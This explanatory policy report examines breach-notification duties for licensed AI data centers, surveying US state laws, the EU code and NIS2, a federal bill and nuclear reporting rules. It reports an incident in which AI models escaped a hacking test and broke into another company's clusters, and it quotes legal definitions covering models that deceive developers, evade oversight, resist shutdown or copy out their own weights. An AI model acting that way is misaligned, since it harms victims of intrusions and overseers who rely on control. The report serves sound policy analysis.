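# Mandatory notification of security breaches at licensed AI compute facilities

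## What is a licensed AI compute facility, and why would its license require breach reports?

A licensed AI compute facility is a large AI data center that a company could run only with a government license. One condition of the license might be mandatory breach notification, which would require the company to tell an outside authority within a set time if someone broke into the facility or stole from it. The idea comes from older industries, especially nuclear power, where licensed companies must report security failures. No general federal license for AI data centers appears to be in force in the United States, so any account of what one should require has to draw on the rules of other industries and on proposals that officials have floated and mostly dropped.

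### Inside the facility

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) defines a data center as a building that houses computers for managing and transmitting data. The largest hold thousands of servers. AI data centers differ from others mostly in their chips. Accelerators, such as GPUs, do the arithmetic of training a model and of running it afterwards (inference). A single accelerator is far too slow to train a leading model, so builders put several in each server and connect the servers with very fast networks, making tens of thousands of chips work as one machine. A training run can last for months, during which the system saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints.

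The finished model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training and without the safeguards the developer built around it. The weights are kept in storage, and also in the accelerators' memory whenever the model is running, so a thief could try to copy them from either place.

The operator is the company that runs the facility, and the tenants are the AI developers and other customers whose work runs on its machines. Sometimes one company is both. When they are different companies, each has information the other lacks. For example, the operator can see that a large volume of data left the building overnight, but perhaps only the tenant can tell that the data was a frontier model.

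The current official view of the dangers comes from a draft by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), numbered SP 800-239 and opened for comment on July 27, divides the facility into four zones: computing, storage, access and management. Users, administrators and outside requests come in through the access zone, and staff configure and monitor the other zones from the management zone. Guo and Tomlinson also describe a "trust dilemma" among three parties. Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe from theft and sabotage, and the operator has to protect the facility from hostile code that a tenant might bring in.

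Their list of threats is long, and parts of it would be unfamiliar to someone who thinks of a breach as a stolen customer database:

- An attacker may break out of one tenant's virtual machine into the host computer or a neighbor's memory. If the operator does not clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next tenant may find remnants of the last one's data.
- Firmware, the software that runs beneath the operating system, can carry an implant that survives a full reinstallation and even a change of disks.
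- Insiders can steal or sabotage models. The draft counts AI agents as insiders too, since they act on their own inside the system.
- In a distillation attack, someone sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. No file leaves the building.

Breaches are also hard to detect. Hardware in these facilities fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and the scale and speed of the work make anomalies difficult to spot in real time. This limits any reporting rule, because operators can report only the breaches they notice.

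The draft sets no duty to report a breach and is voluntary for private companies, though that may change. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications became binding through government contracts. It also notes that the draft's security measures fall more heavily on operators than on tenants or model owners. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that established standards for AI data center security are lacking, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, surveyed the most widely used security standards to find where their assumptions fail for AI.

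NIST has left the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, and the staff to a separate effort. A license would almost certainly need to cover them, because data centers can be attacked physically. In March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third data center, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby (Fortune, 2026).

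### What a license adds to a law

A company that breaks a general law can usually keep operating while it faces a fine or a lawsuit. Under a licensing system, a company can't run the facility at all until the licensing authority, a government body, grants permission, which comes with conditions. If the operator breaks one, the authority can tighten the terms, suspend the license or revoke it. For a company that has spent billions of dollars on chips that lose value every year, a suspension of a few months could easily cost more than any likely fine.

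Licensing also has less obvious advantages. The authority knows exactly who its licensees are, can write conditions for a particular site, and can send inspectors to compare the operator's logs with the reports it filed. A general reporting law has to define in advance which companies it covers, and the government may have little idea whether a company that filed no reports had a reportable breach.

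Shutting a facility is a severe penalty that also punishes tenants who did nothing wrong, so the authority may hesitate to impose it, and operators will know that. An operator that fears losing its license also has a reason not to look too closely for intruders. The license binds only its holder, so a tenant that discovers a theft of its own model weights would not have to report it to the authority unless the operator's contracts passed on the duty or another law required it to report.

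### What officials and companies have proposed

Most American proposals for AI licensing would cover models and their developers. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing the developers of advanced models, and its license conditions included a program for reporting adverse incidents. Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI*, also from May 2023, came closest to proposing a facility license. It called for licensing the data centers that test or run the most capable models. To qualify, an operator would have had to show adequate cybersecurity and physical security. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals.

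The Commerce Department proposed a milder approach that required reporting but no license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described a rule that would require developers of the most powerful models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report regularly to the government on their development work, their cybersecurity measures and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The proposed threshold for a cluster was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. An Nvidia H100, a standard accelerator of the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach that peak.

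The Bureau of Industry and Security announcement includes no duty to report a breach. Officials would have learned what security measures an operator had, but not necessarily that someone had breached them. The proposal grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which the government has since repealed, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes. No final rule appears to have followed, and it is unclear whether the department formally withdrew the proposal.

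Export controls have come closer to the bargain that a license involves. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. Providers could obtain more by meeting strong security standards and agreeing to strict reporting rules, according to Jenner & Block. This permission covered receiving chips abroad, not running a data center in the United States. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule that May. In March 2026 the Trump administration withdrew a later draft rule, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. A week earlier the department had promised that its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome" framework, but people who knew the draft thought it also looked burdensome.

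State legislators have mostly worried about the resources data centers use. For example, California's AB 2619, included in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting*, would require a data center's owner or operator to give its water supplier an estimate of water use, under penalty of perjury, before applying for a business license. The bill links reporting to licensing, but only for water use. Some state AI laws require developers to report certain safety incidents but don't require anyone to hold a license.

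### An intrusion that the government did not hear about

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from an employee discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a syndicated New York Times story, reported that executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private person who, as far as they knew, was not working for another country, and so saw no threat to national security. The account rests on two anonymous sources, but OpenAI confirmed part of it. According to FOX Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023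 breach*, a spokesperson said the company had informed its board and employees and had fixed the underlying flaw.

The executives may well have been right about the hacker. But the victim alone decided whether a theft of AI secrets concerned the government, based on its own guess about who the thief was. A reporting duty would take that decision away from the victim. The duty would have to be broad, because a rule limited to the machines holding the models would not have covered this intrusion.

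OpenAI later published a notice, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), after a breach at a vendor exposed information about its users. Companies have long had legal and commercial reasons to disclose the loss of customers' data, but those reasons are much weaker when a company loses its own designs.

Other victims have been more open. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its internal clusters and taken credentials. The company published an account within days and reported the attack to law enforcement, although it did not yet know who was behind it, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test of their hacking ability.

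The closest recent parallel to a breach at a licensed facility is probably the one at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, partly on rented machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered a first intrusion on October 6. On October 23, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted its research machines, and by the next day they had used the provider to reach Fireworks' own development systems. The two incidents exposed secrets, datasets and incomplete models from a limited set of accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), which relays the company's bulletin. Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, says it first heard of the incident on November 2, more than a week after the attack had spread from the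 operator to its tenant, and learned only on November 6 that the attackers might have reached its customers' data.

### Four purposes of a breach report

A breach report can bring help during an attack, warn other possible targets, let the authority check that the operator is complying with its license, or add to a record of cases that everyone can learn from. Each purpose requires a different report. The rough timings below are based on what each reader would do with the information.

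| Purpose | When it is useful | What it should contain | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help during the attack | Within hours | A few facts, first guesses, a person to call | Government responders and investigators |
| Warning others | Hours to days | The method of attack and how to block it; seldom the victim's name | Other operators, tenants, makers of the affected products |
| Checking compliance | Days to weeks | A full, dated account of what failed and when the operator knew | The licensing authority |
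| Learning from many cases | Months | Causes and costs in a standard form, including near misses | Researchers, standards bodies, eventually the public |

Help has to come quickly because attackers can do serious damage within hours. Google's investigators, whose work Greig describes, have seen criminals use stolen access to AI models to run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. But early reports are often wrong. W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* reports that Amazon first said "objects" had caused sparks and fire at one of its Gulf data centers, and only later said they were drones. If the authority held operators to every word of a first report, their lawyers would sensibly delay it until the facts were firm, and by then it might be too late to help.

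A warning needs enough technical detail for outsiders to act on, but it can usually omit the victim's identity. Sometimes the most useful recipient is the maker of a faulty product. When OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw in a vendor's software, OpenAI told the vendor so that it could fix the flaw for all its customers. Sending the same details to a wide audience before a fix exists could help other attackers.

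The victim's name and the exact times matter most when the authority checks compliance. The authority also needs a way to find breaches that operators didn't report. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) described how outside researchers had uncovered thefts of users' prompts from three AI hosting firms. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to such firms, responded by removing 125 endpoints from the list it treats as retaining no data. Under a license, such a discovery would prompt the authority to check whether the operators had known about the thefts and whether they had reported them.

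Lessons from a breach are better drawn after the investigation ends, when more facts are known. A week after OpenAI identified its models as responsible for an incident, it was still adding facts, including that the models had entered four accounts on other services during the same incident. A database built from first-day reports would have missed those accounts. A database meant for learning would also need to include near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Operators have little reason to volunteer these to the body that can close their facilities.

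The sharpest conflict in breach reporting is that telling responders what they need to know may also mean admitting that the operator broke its license. For example, an engineer might tell the government that someone left an administrator's password exposed.

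## What must AI developers and data-center operators report today?

If someone copied the weights of a leading AI model from an American data center today, the victim would probably have no duty under any AI law to tell the government. California requires AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, but both states count weight theft only if it leads to death or injury. Neither law applies to data-center operators. The European Union requires more of both developers and operators. A bill in Congress would require developers, but not operators, to report weight theft in its own right.

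### State laws for developers

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It binds frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

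- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means, roughly, that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.
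- The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The condition in the first item removes most of its value as a breach notification rule. Suppose criminals copy a model's weights in March and use them in September to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The developer does not have to report the theft in March. Its 15-day deadline starts running only when it discovers that the theft led to the death, and by then the thieves have had the model for half a year. Someone must also establish that the attackers used that particular model, which may never happen.

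SB 53 sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. When a critical safety incident threatens to kill or badly hurt someone very soon, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so on a plain reading it would not cover a dangerous theft until the theft had injured somebody. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server might be an exception, because if it deceived its developer in the process, the event could fall under the fourth category without any injury.

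The law's chapter on whistleblowers contains a second, wider definition that includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not expand what the developer must report.

According to the National Law Review, the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act covered the theft or accidental release of model weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that definition with California's four categories, including the condition of death or bodily injury. The governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from Wiley Rein. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties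 by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York kept a much shorter deadline than California's. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The shorter deadline makes little difference for weight theft, however, because it also starts only after the injury.

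The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same four categories and injury condition, and it requires developers to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that developers have 72 hours to report once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

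California and New York require every frontier developer to report, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large ones, with revenue above $500 million a year. A smaller company that trained a model past the computing threshold would therefore face no fine for failing to report.

Two features of New York's law could still matter for weight theft. First, the state office that runs it may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, although a court might doubt that the office could use this power to restore what the legislature had just removed. Second, like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights, and fines them for breaking it. A developer that promised in its framework to report thefts would therefore risk a fine if it failed to report one, but developers don't have to make that promise.

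New York has also taken a small step toward licensing. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement on file before it can build, release or run a frontier model in the state. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration and that the attorney general has set up an enforcement team. But a developer only has to file the statement and pay its share of the office's costs, and it can begin without a state inspection. The statement covers the company, not the data centers it uses.

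### The European code for developers

A developer that follows the EU's code of practice has less time to report a theft of weights than to report a death. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay. It sets no number of days for them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers may sign as a way of showing that they comply, supplies the deadlines. The first report must reach the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within:

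- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights,
- 10 days for a death,
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights.

Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event is enough to require a report. The code's broad definition of exfiltration includes any access to weights in secure storage, or transfer of them out of it, by an unauthorized person or by the model itself. This seems to cover an intruder who opened the files but copied nothing.

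The AI Act's legal support for this deadline is less certain. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. Weight theft is not on that list, and under the code, the Act's definitions take priority wherever the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that a theft with no visible consequences is not legally a serious incident. That argument would look weak from a company that had signed the code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such thefts. A license condition could avoid the dispute by making weight theft reportable regardless of harm.

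The code lets a developer submit its initial report in the first few days, before its investigation is finished. The report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the response so far, and the developer can mark what it does not yet know. The root-cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Because nobody can reliably take back a copied file, a theft counts as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm where possible and reduce the remaining risk.

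To make reporting less frightening, the European Commission takes the position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this principle is still unproven in practice. The Commission also published a standard form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. It could not enforce the rules for these models until August 2, 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, so there is still very little evidence of how strictly it will apply them.

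### Representative Moran's bill

The U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would bring federal law closer to the European code and go further than the code on attempted thefts. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on June 25, 2026, as H.R. 9477. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, his office said the United States has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong." In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed one sponsor, no amendments and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

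The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Any company that trained such a model would have to report, as would a company that modified a model enough to bring it over the threshold. The report would be due within seven days of the developer knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of these things had happened:

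- A model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain access it should not have, other than in a test built to provoke this.
- Someone gains unauthorized access to model weights, steals them, or makes an attempt that the developer reasonably judges had a credible prospect of success. Evidence that weights have leaked also counts, as does a model's own attempt to move its weights out.
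- A model shows capabilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks on important systems.
- A model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, where this could have serious implications for security or safety.
- A model could help people to build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that they could not otherwise build.
- A near miss occurs.
- Something else happens that the Secretary has added to the list by regulation.

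The list mixes security breaches with discoveries about what a model can do. For a breach rule, the second item and the near misses matter most. The second item does not require an injury, and it covers attempted thefts as well as successful ones. The developer judges what counts as a "credible prospect", but that judgment must be reasonable, and the department could later question it. Without some filter like this, developers would have to report every automated probe of their networks.

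The definition of a near miss is unusually narrow. It covers only events in which serious harm was reasonably likely and the developer's own safeguards played no part in preventing it. If an intruder reached the server holding a model's weights and left because he did not recognize what he had found, the developer would have to report it. The near-miss provision would not apply if the developer's alarm had driven him out, though the event might still count as a credible attempt. This definition is a sensible way to find weaknesses that nobody has fixed, but it would miss cases in which the last of several safeguards held after the others had failed, and those are often just as instructive.

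Developers would have at most seven days to report. The Secretary could shorten that period and would have to require faster reports when there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Developers could file an incomplete report and add facts later. The Secretary would then have 48 hours to notify ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report involving such a risk, and 30 days to notify them of supplemental reports.

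In return, developers would get strong protection. Reports would be exempt from public-records laws. Nobody could use a report, or material prepared solely for it, as evidence against the developer that filed it in a civil, criminal or administrative case. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. However, agencies could still use a report to respond to a danger, and the department could use it to enforce the reporting duty. A developer would also remain liable for the underlying conduct if someone proved the case from independent information.

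This use restriction would probably encourage candor, but it would need changes to fit a license. Suppose an operator reported that an intruder had entered through a door with a broken lock. Under the same restriction, a licensing authority could use the report to deal with the intruder. It could not use the report to require a new lock as a condition of the license, because that would be regulation, unless the requirement counted as preventing a risk to national security or public safety. That exception might cover most serious cases, or a court might read it narrowly. Anyone borrowing the clause for a license would need to settle the exception's scope in advance.

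The Secretary could impose a civil penalty of up to $2 million for failing to report, after notice and a chance for a hearing, with each day of a continuing violation a separate offense. A developer that reported a theft 30 days late could in theory face $60 million. That is far more than California's cap of $1 million per violation, although the Secretary would have to consider good-faith efforts and other mitigating factors. The department could also demand records, issue subpoenas and order a developer to provide information it had left out.

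The bill contains no clause overriding state law, so developers would still have to report to the states. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal law in place of their own reporting rules. The bill's seven-day deadline might not count as equivalent to New York's 72-hour deadline, even though the bill covers many more events.

None of these requirements would apply to a data-center operator that does not develop models. If such an operator found signs of tampering in the memory of its accelerators and did not tell the tenant, it would not have violated the bill. The tenant's reporting deadline would not start either, because the tenant would not know or believe that an incident had occurred.

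### Operators in the EU and Britain

The EU covers data-center operators separately, under its general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive. A company in a covered sector must send an early warning to the national authority or response team within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must also send a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity. The final report is due within a month of that notification or, if the incident is still going on then, within a month after the company has dealt with it.

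The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines which incidents are "significant" for cloud and data-center companies, among others. It has been in force since November 7, 2024, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*. Some of its tests apply to every company it covers. One of these, according to a summary by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers network access that is successful, apparently malicious and capable of causing severe operational disruption, even if no disruption occurs. Another covers the theft of a company's own trade secrets, which would include many thefts of weights from a cloud company that builds its own models.

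The European Commission's *Significant incidents with regard to data centre service providers* (2024) sets further tests for data centers. An incident is significant if a data-center service becomes completely unavailable or is limited for more than an hour, or if a suspected malicious act compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data connected with the service. Compromised physical access to the data center is also enough by itself, so an operator that found a stranger in the server hall would have to report it even if every machine was still running and no data was missing. No American AI law has a similar test for physical access.

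The European scheme has one large gap for AI. The directive's preamble excludes data centers that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A developer that trained models in its own data center and sold no computing to others might therefore fall outside the data-center rules, though it could still come under NIS2 for some other service. The biggest AI companies are building more of their own capacity, so this exclusion may matter more now than when legislators wrote it.

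Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would handle that case better. As introduced in November 2025, it covers data centers with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if they are in-house. A large AI training site uses far more than that. Operators would have to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre of an incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. They would also have to tell customers likely to be affected, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires. The reporting duty would also cover some near misses, because it includes incidents that could have had a significant effect. The bill was still before the House of Commons in early 2026, so these terms could change.

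### American government contracts

In the United States, an operator's clearest reporting duties come from selling services to the government. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has long told providers to report security incidents within an hour of identifying them. Defense Department rules give contractors 72 hours from discovery to report cyber incidents that affect sensitive defense information, and require them to preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. These duties are tied to government work and do not automatically cover the rest of an operator's business.

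*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes a broader proposed rule for contractors that would apply to "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but unclassified government data. Contractors would have to report unauthorized access within 72 hours of discovering it. Lawyers who follow the rule told Starks that it could become final as early as the end of 2026.

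A compute license would set off arguments like those over this proposal. Industry groups objected strongly to an earlier draft, which had an eight-hour deadline and included suspected incidents. Some still object to 72 hours, and the Aerospace Industries Association has asked for 30 days. One industry source said 72 hours was largely a policy decision and did not rest on any study of what works best. The Chamber of Commerce complained that contractors would have to report to separate contacts at each agency instead of one central office. Contractors also often can't tell which of their information the rule covers, because agencies do not always mark it.

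That last problem would be worse in an AI data center, where an operator running thousands of machines for several tenants may not know which machines hold government information. Even if it does know, the rule protects government data and would normally not cover a private developer's weights, however valuable or dangerous the model. Two thefts through the same flaw could therefore have different legal results, depending on whose files were on the disks.

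### Conditions on chips sent abroad

American officials have made reporting a condition of letting some overseas AI data centers buy advanced chips. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have made this systematic, but officials still attach such conditions to individual approvals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements."

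The announcement did not spell out those requirements. They may include a duty to report break-ins, or they may deal mainly with where the chips are and who uses them, the usual concern of export control. The rules are also still changing. The department issued another interim final rule on AI chips in November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive.

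These approvals show that the department is willing to attach security conditions to computing power itself, but they apply only to chips going abroad. A company that installs the same chips in Texas needs no export authorization, so the department has no similar opportunity to ask for reports.

### Breaches that no authority would hear about

The table below covers a privately owned U.S. data center that hosts a commercial developer's frontier model. Every row except the last assumes that no government or personal data is involved. The table omits disclosure to investors, which depends on whether the company is publicly traded and how much the breach affects its finances.

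| Event | Who must report it to an American authority today |
|---|---|
| An intruder copies the model's weights and nobody is hurt | Nobody |
| A credible attempt to steal the weights fails | Nobody |
| The operator finds a firmware implant before any data leaves | Nobody |
| An unauthorized person gets into the server hall | Nobody |
| A thief takes training methods or source code | Nobody |
| Stolen weights lead to a death | The developer, in California within 15 days; in New York within 72 hours from 2027 |
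| An intruder reaches sensitive defense information | The defense contractor, within 72 hours |

Several leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the European code in the first row. If thieves took one of their models from a data center in Virginia, the developer would have to report the theft to the AI Office in Brussels within five days but might not have to report it to the US federal government. Meta declined to sign the code, so it might not have to report a theft to either.

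Victims can report breaches voluntarily, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. State laws require companies to disclose many thefts of personal data. The federal reporting rule for critical infrastructure, known as CIRCIA, could fill several of the empty rows, but it was still unfinished in October 2026.

An operator's failure to tell its own tenant about a breach is harder to fix. Most of the early signs, such as altered firmware or strange traffic on the management network, appear on systems that only the operator can see. Whether it has to tell the tenant depends mostly on their contract. Notion waited more than a week to hear about the breach at Fireworks, and a developer in the same position could not report a theft under California's law or Moran's bill until its supplier disclosed it.

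## How do licensed nuclear sites report security events?

When an intruder enters or tries to enter the protected area of a nuclear power plant, the plant's operator must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors and nuclear material, within four hours. If attackers open fire, the operator must call within 15 minutes. If a camera breaks and a guard promptly takes its place, the operator only has to record the fault. This graded system would transfer quite well to the fences, doors and guards of an AI data center. It suits the theft of model weights much less well, because a thief can copy them remotely without removing the originals. The NRC also has a rule for reporting cyberattacks, but as of June 2026 no company had filed a report under it.

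### Deadlines for physical events

The rules for reporting physical security events are in sections 73.1200 to 73.1215 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to licensees, the companies that hold NRC licenses, at power reactors, fuel plants, stores of spent fuel and some smaller sites. The table summarizes the main categories in *Notification of physical security events* (2023) from the eCFR (the government's online text of the rules) and adds an invented example of each.

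| Deadline | Main events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Call within 15 minutes | Guards begin responding to an actual or imminent attack, or officials warn of one within the next 12 hours | Gunmen open fire at the gate |
| Call within 1 hour | Someone steals nuclear material, badly damages a reactor, or tampers with it enough to interrupt its operation; attempts and threats count too | Guards stop a worker who is carrying enriched uranium to his car |
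| Call within 4 hours | An unauthorized person enters a protected area, or someone brings in contraband; attempts count too | A man climbs the fence and guards catch him |
| Call within 8 hours | A security failure could let someone in, and the licensee did not cover the gap in time | A camera fails and nobody watches that stretch of fence |
| Log within 24 hours | A security failure could have let someone in, but the licensee covered the gap in time | A camera fails and a guard promptly takes its place |

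A broken camera can be a reportable event, which the licensee must tell the NRC about, or a recordable event, which it only has to log. Which one it is depends on whether the licensee covers the gap within the time its own security plan allows. This gives the licensee a reason to post a guard quickly, to avoid having to notify the NRC, and it means the NRC isn't notified of every broken lock. But the NRC may not learn of a pattern of small failures until an inspector reads the log. The licensee must record the cause of each failure, any human error behind it and whether the same thing has failed before, so the inspector should be able to see the pattern.

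For an attack, the time limit for reporting runs from when the guards begin their response. That moment is fairly easy to establish afterwards, and nobody has to decide how serious the attack is before the time limit starts. For most other events, it runs from discovery. In the one-hour category, the licensee can't wait for proof, because "reason to believe" that someone has attempted or threatened the act is enough to require a report.

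The deadline for reporting an act often depends on its consequences. Suppose a technician tampers with a reactor's equipment. The licensee has one hour to call the NRC if the tampering interrupts normal operation, four hours if it could stop guards from protecting the equipment that prevents a radioactive release, and eight hours if it does neither. For police warnings, the deadline depends on how soon the attack is expected. The licensee must call within 15 minutes if the attack is expected tonight, but has an hour if it is expected next week. The licensee doesn't have to report a warning that came from the NRC.

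Two other events that must be reported within four hours are useful precedents for AI. A licensee must report a newly discovered weakness that could defeat its plan for defending the site, even if nobody has exploited it. If engineers found an old drainage tunnel running under the fence to a critical building, the licensee might well have to report it. A licensee must also tell the NRC when it has reported a security matter to the police or another law enforcement agency, or when a police response is likely to attract reporters. As a result, the NRC should seldom learn about trouble at a licensed site from the news.

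### The separate rule for cyberattacks

Section 73.77 covers cyberattacks on nuclear power plants. The NRC first planned to include them in its rule on physical events, but separated the two in 2013 and finished the cyber rule in 2015. According to the eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications*, a licensee must call:

- within one hour of discovering an attack that harmed a safety, security or emergency-preparedness function, for example by disabling the plant's alarms,
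- within four hours of discovering an attack that could have caused such harm, such as malware that technicians found on a control computer before it ran,
- within four hours of discovering an actual or suspected attack by an insider, meaning someone with physical or electronic access to the protected systems,
- within eight hours of receiving information that may point to planning for an attack, such as a stranger asking engineers which software runs the control room.

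Cyber events have no 15-minute category. Licensees log lesser problems within 24 hours, as they do for physical events. A licensee must also call within four hours if it has told another government agency about a cyber event that the rule would not otherwise cover.

Licensed sites must report any suspected insider attack, even one that could not have done harm. The regulation gives no reason, but an insider has already passed most of the defenses that would stop an outsider, so waiting for evidence of damage would be risky.

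It is hard to tell how well the rule works. When the NRC (2026) proposed changing it, the agency acknowledged that no licensee had ever made a notification under it. Licensees had instead used the channels for safety problems and physical security events. The rule partly allows this, since a company that reports an event under the safety rules does not have to report it again, although it should mention the cyber criteria that apply. Plants may therefore have had cyber incidents that were never reported under this rule, but the part of the nuclear system most relevant to a data center has almost no history of its own to learn from.

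### Reporting suspicious activity

Licensees must also report signs that someone may be preparing an attack. Section 73.1215 gives them four hours from discovery to decide whether an activity is suspicious and to report it if they judge that it is. The regulation's examples include people watching the site from a public place, drones flying close by, and outsiders pressing employees for details of the security program.

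The licensee makes its calls in a fixed order: the local police, the nearest FBI field office, the NRC and, if an aircraft is involved, the local air traffic control tower. The police probably come first because they can reach the site soonest. Licensees must also arrange an FBI contact in advance and write down whom to call, so nobody has to look for the right number during a security event.

When it issued the physical rules, the NRC (2023) explained that attackers usually gather information and watch a target before they strike, and that this stage offers the best chance to stop them. It also promised not to dispute a licensee's judgment about whether something was suspicious. Inspectors would instead check whether the licensee had procedures, trained its staff and kept its contacts current. That should encourage reporting, because a licensee has little to fear from misjudging an event.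 But it would also be hard to penalize a licensee that dismissed almost everything as innocent, as long as it passed those checks.

### From the first call to the written report

Every call to the NRC goes to its Headquarters Operations Center, which is staffed 24 hours a day. In the first call about an attack, which a guard supervisor could make in under a minute, the licensee has to give only the site's name, the type of attack, and whether the attack is imminent, in progress or over.

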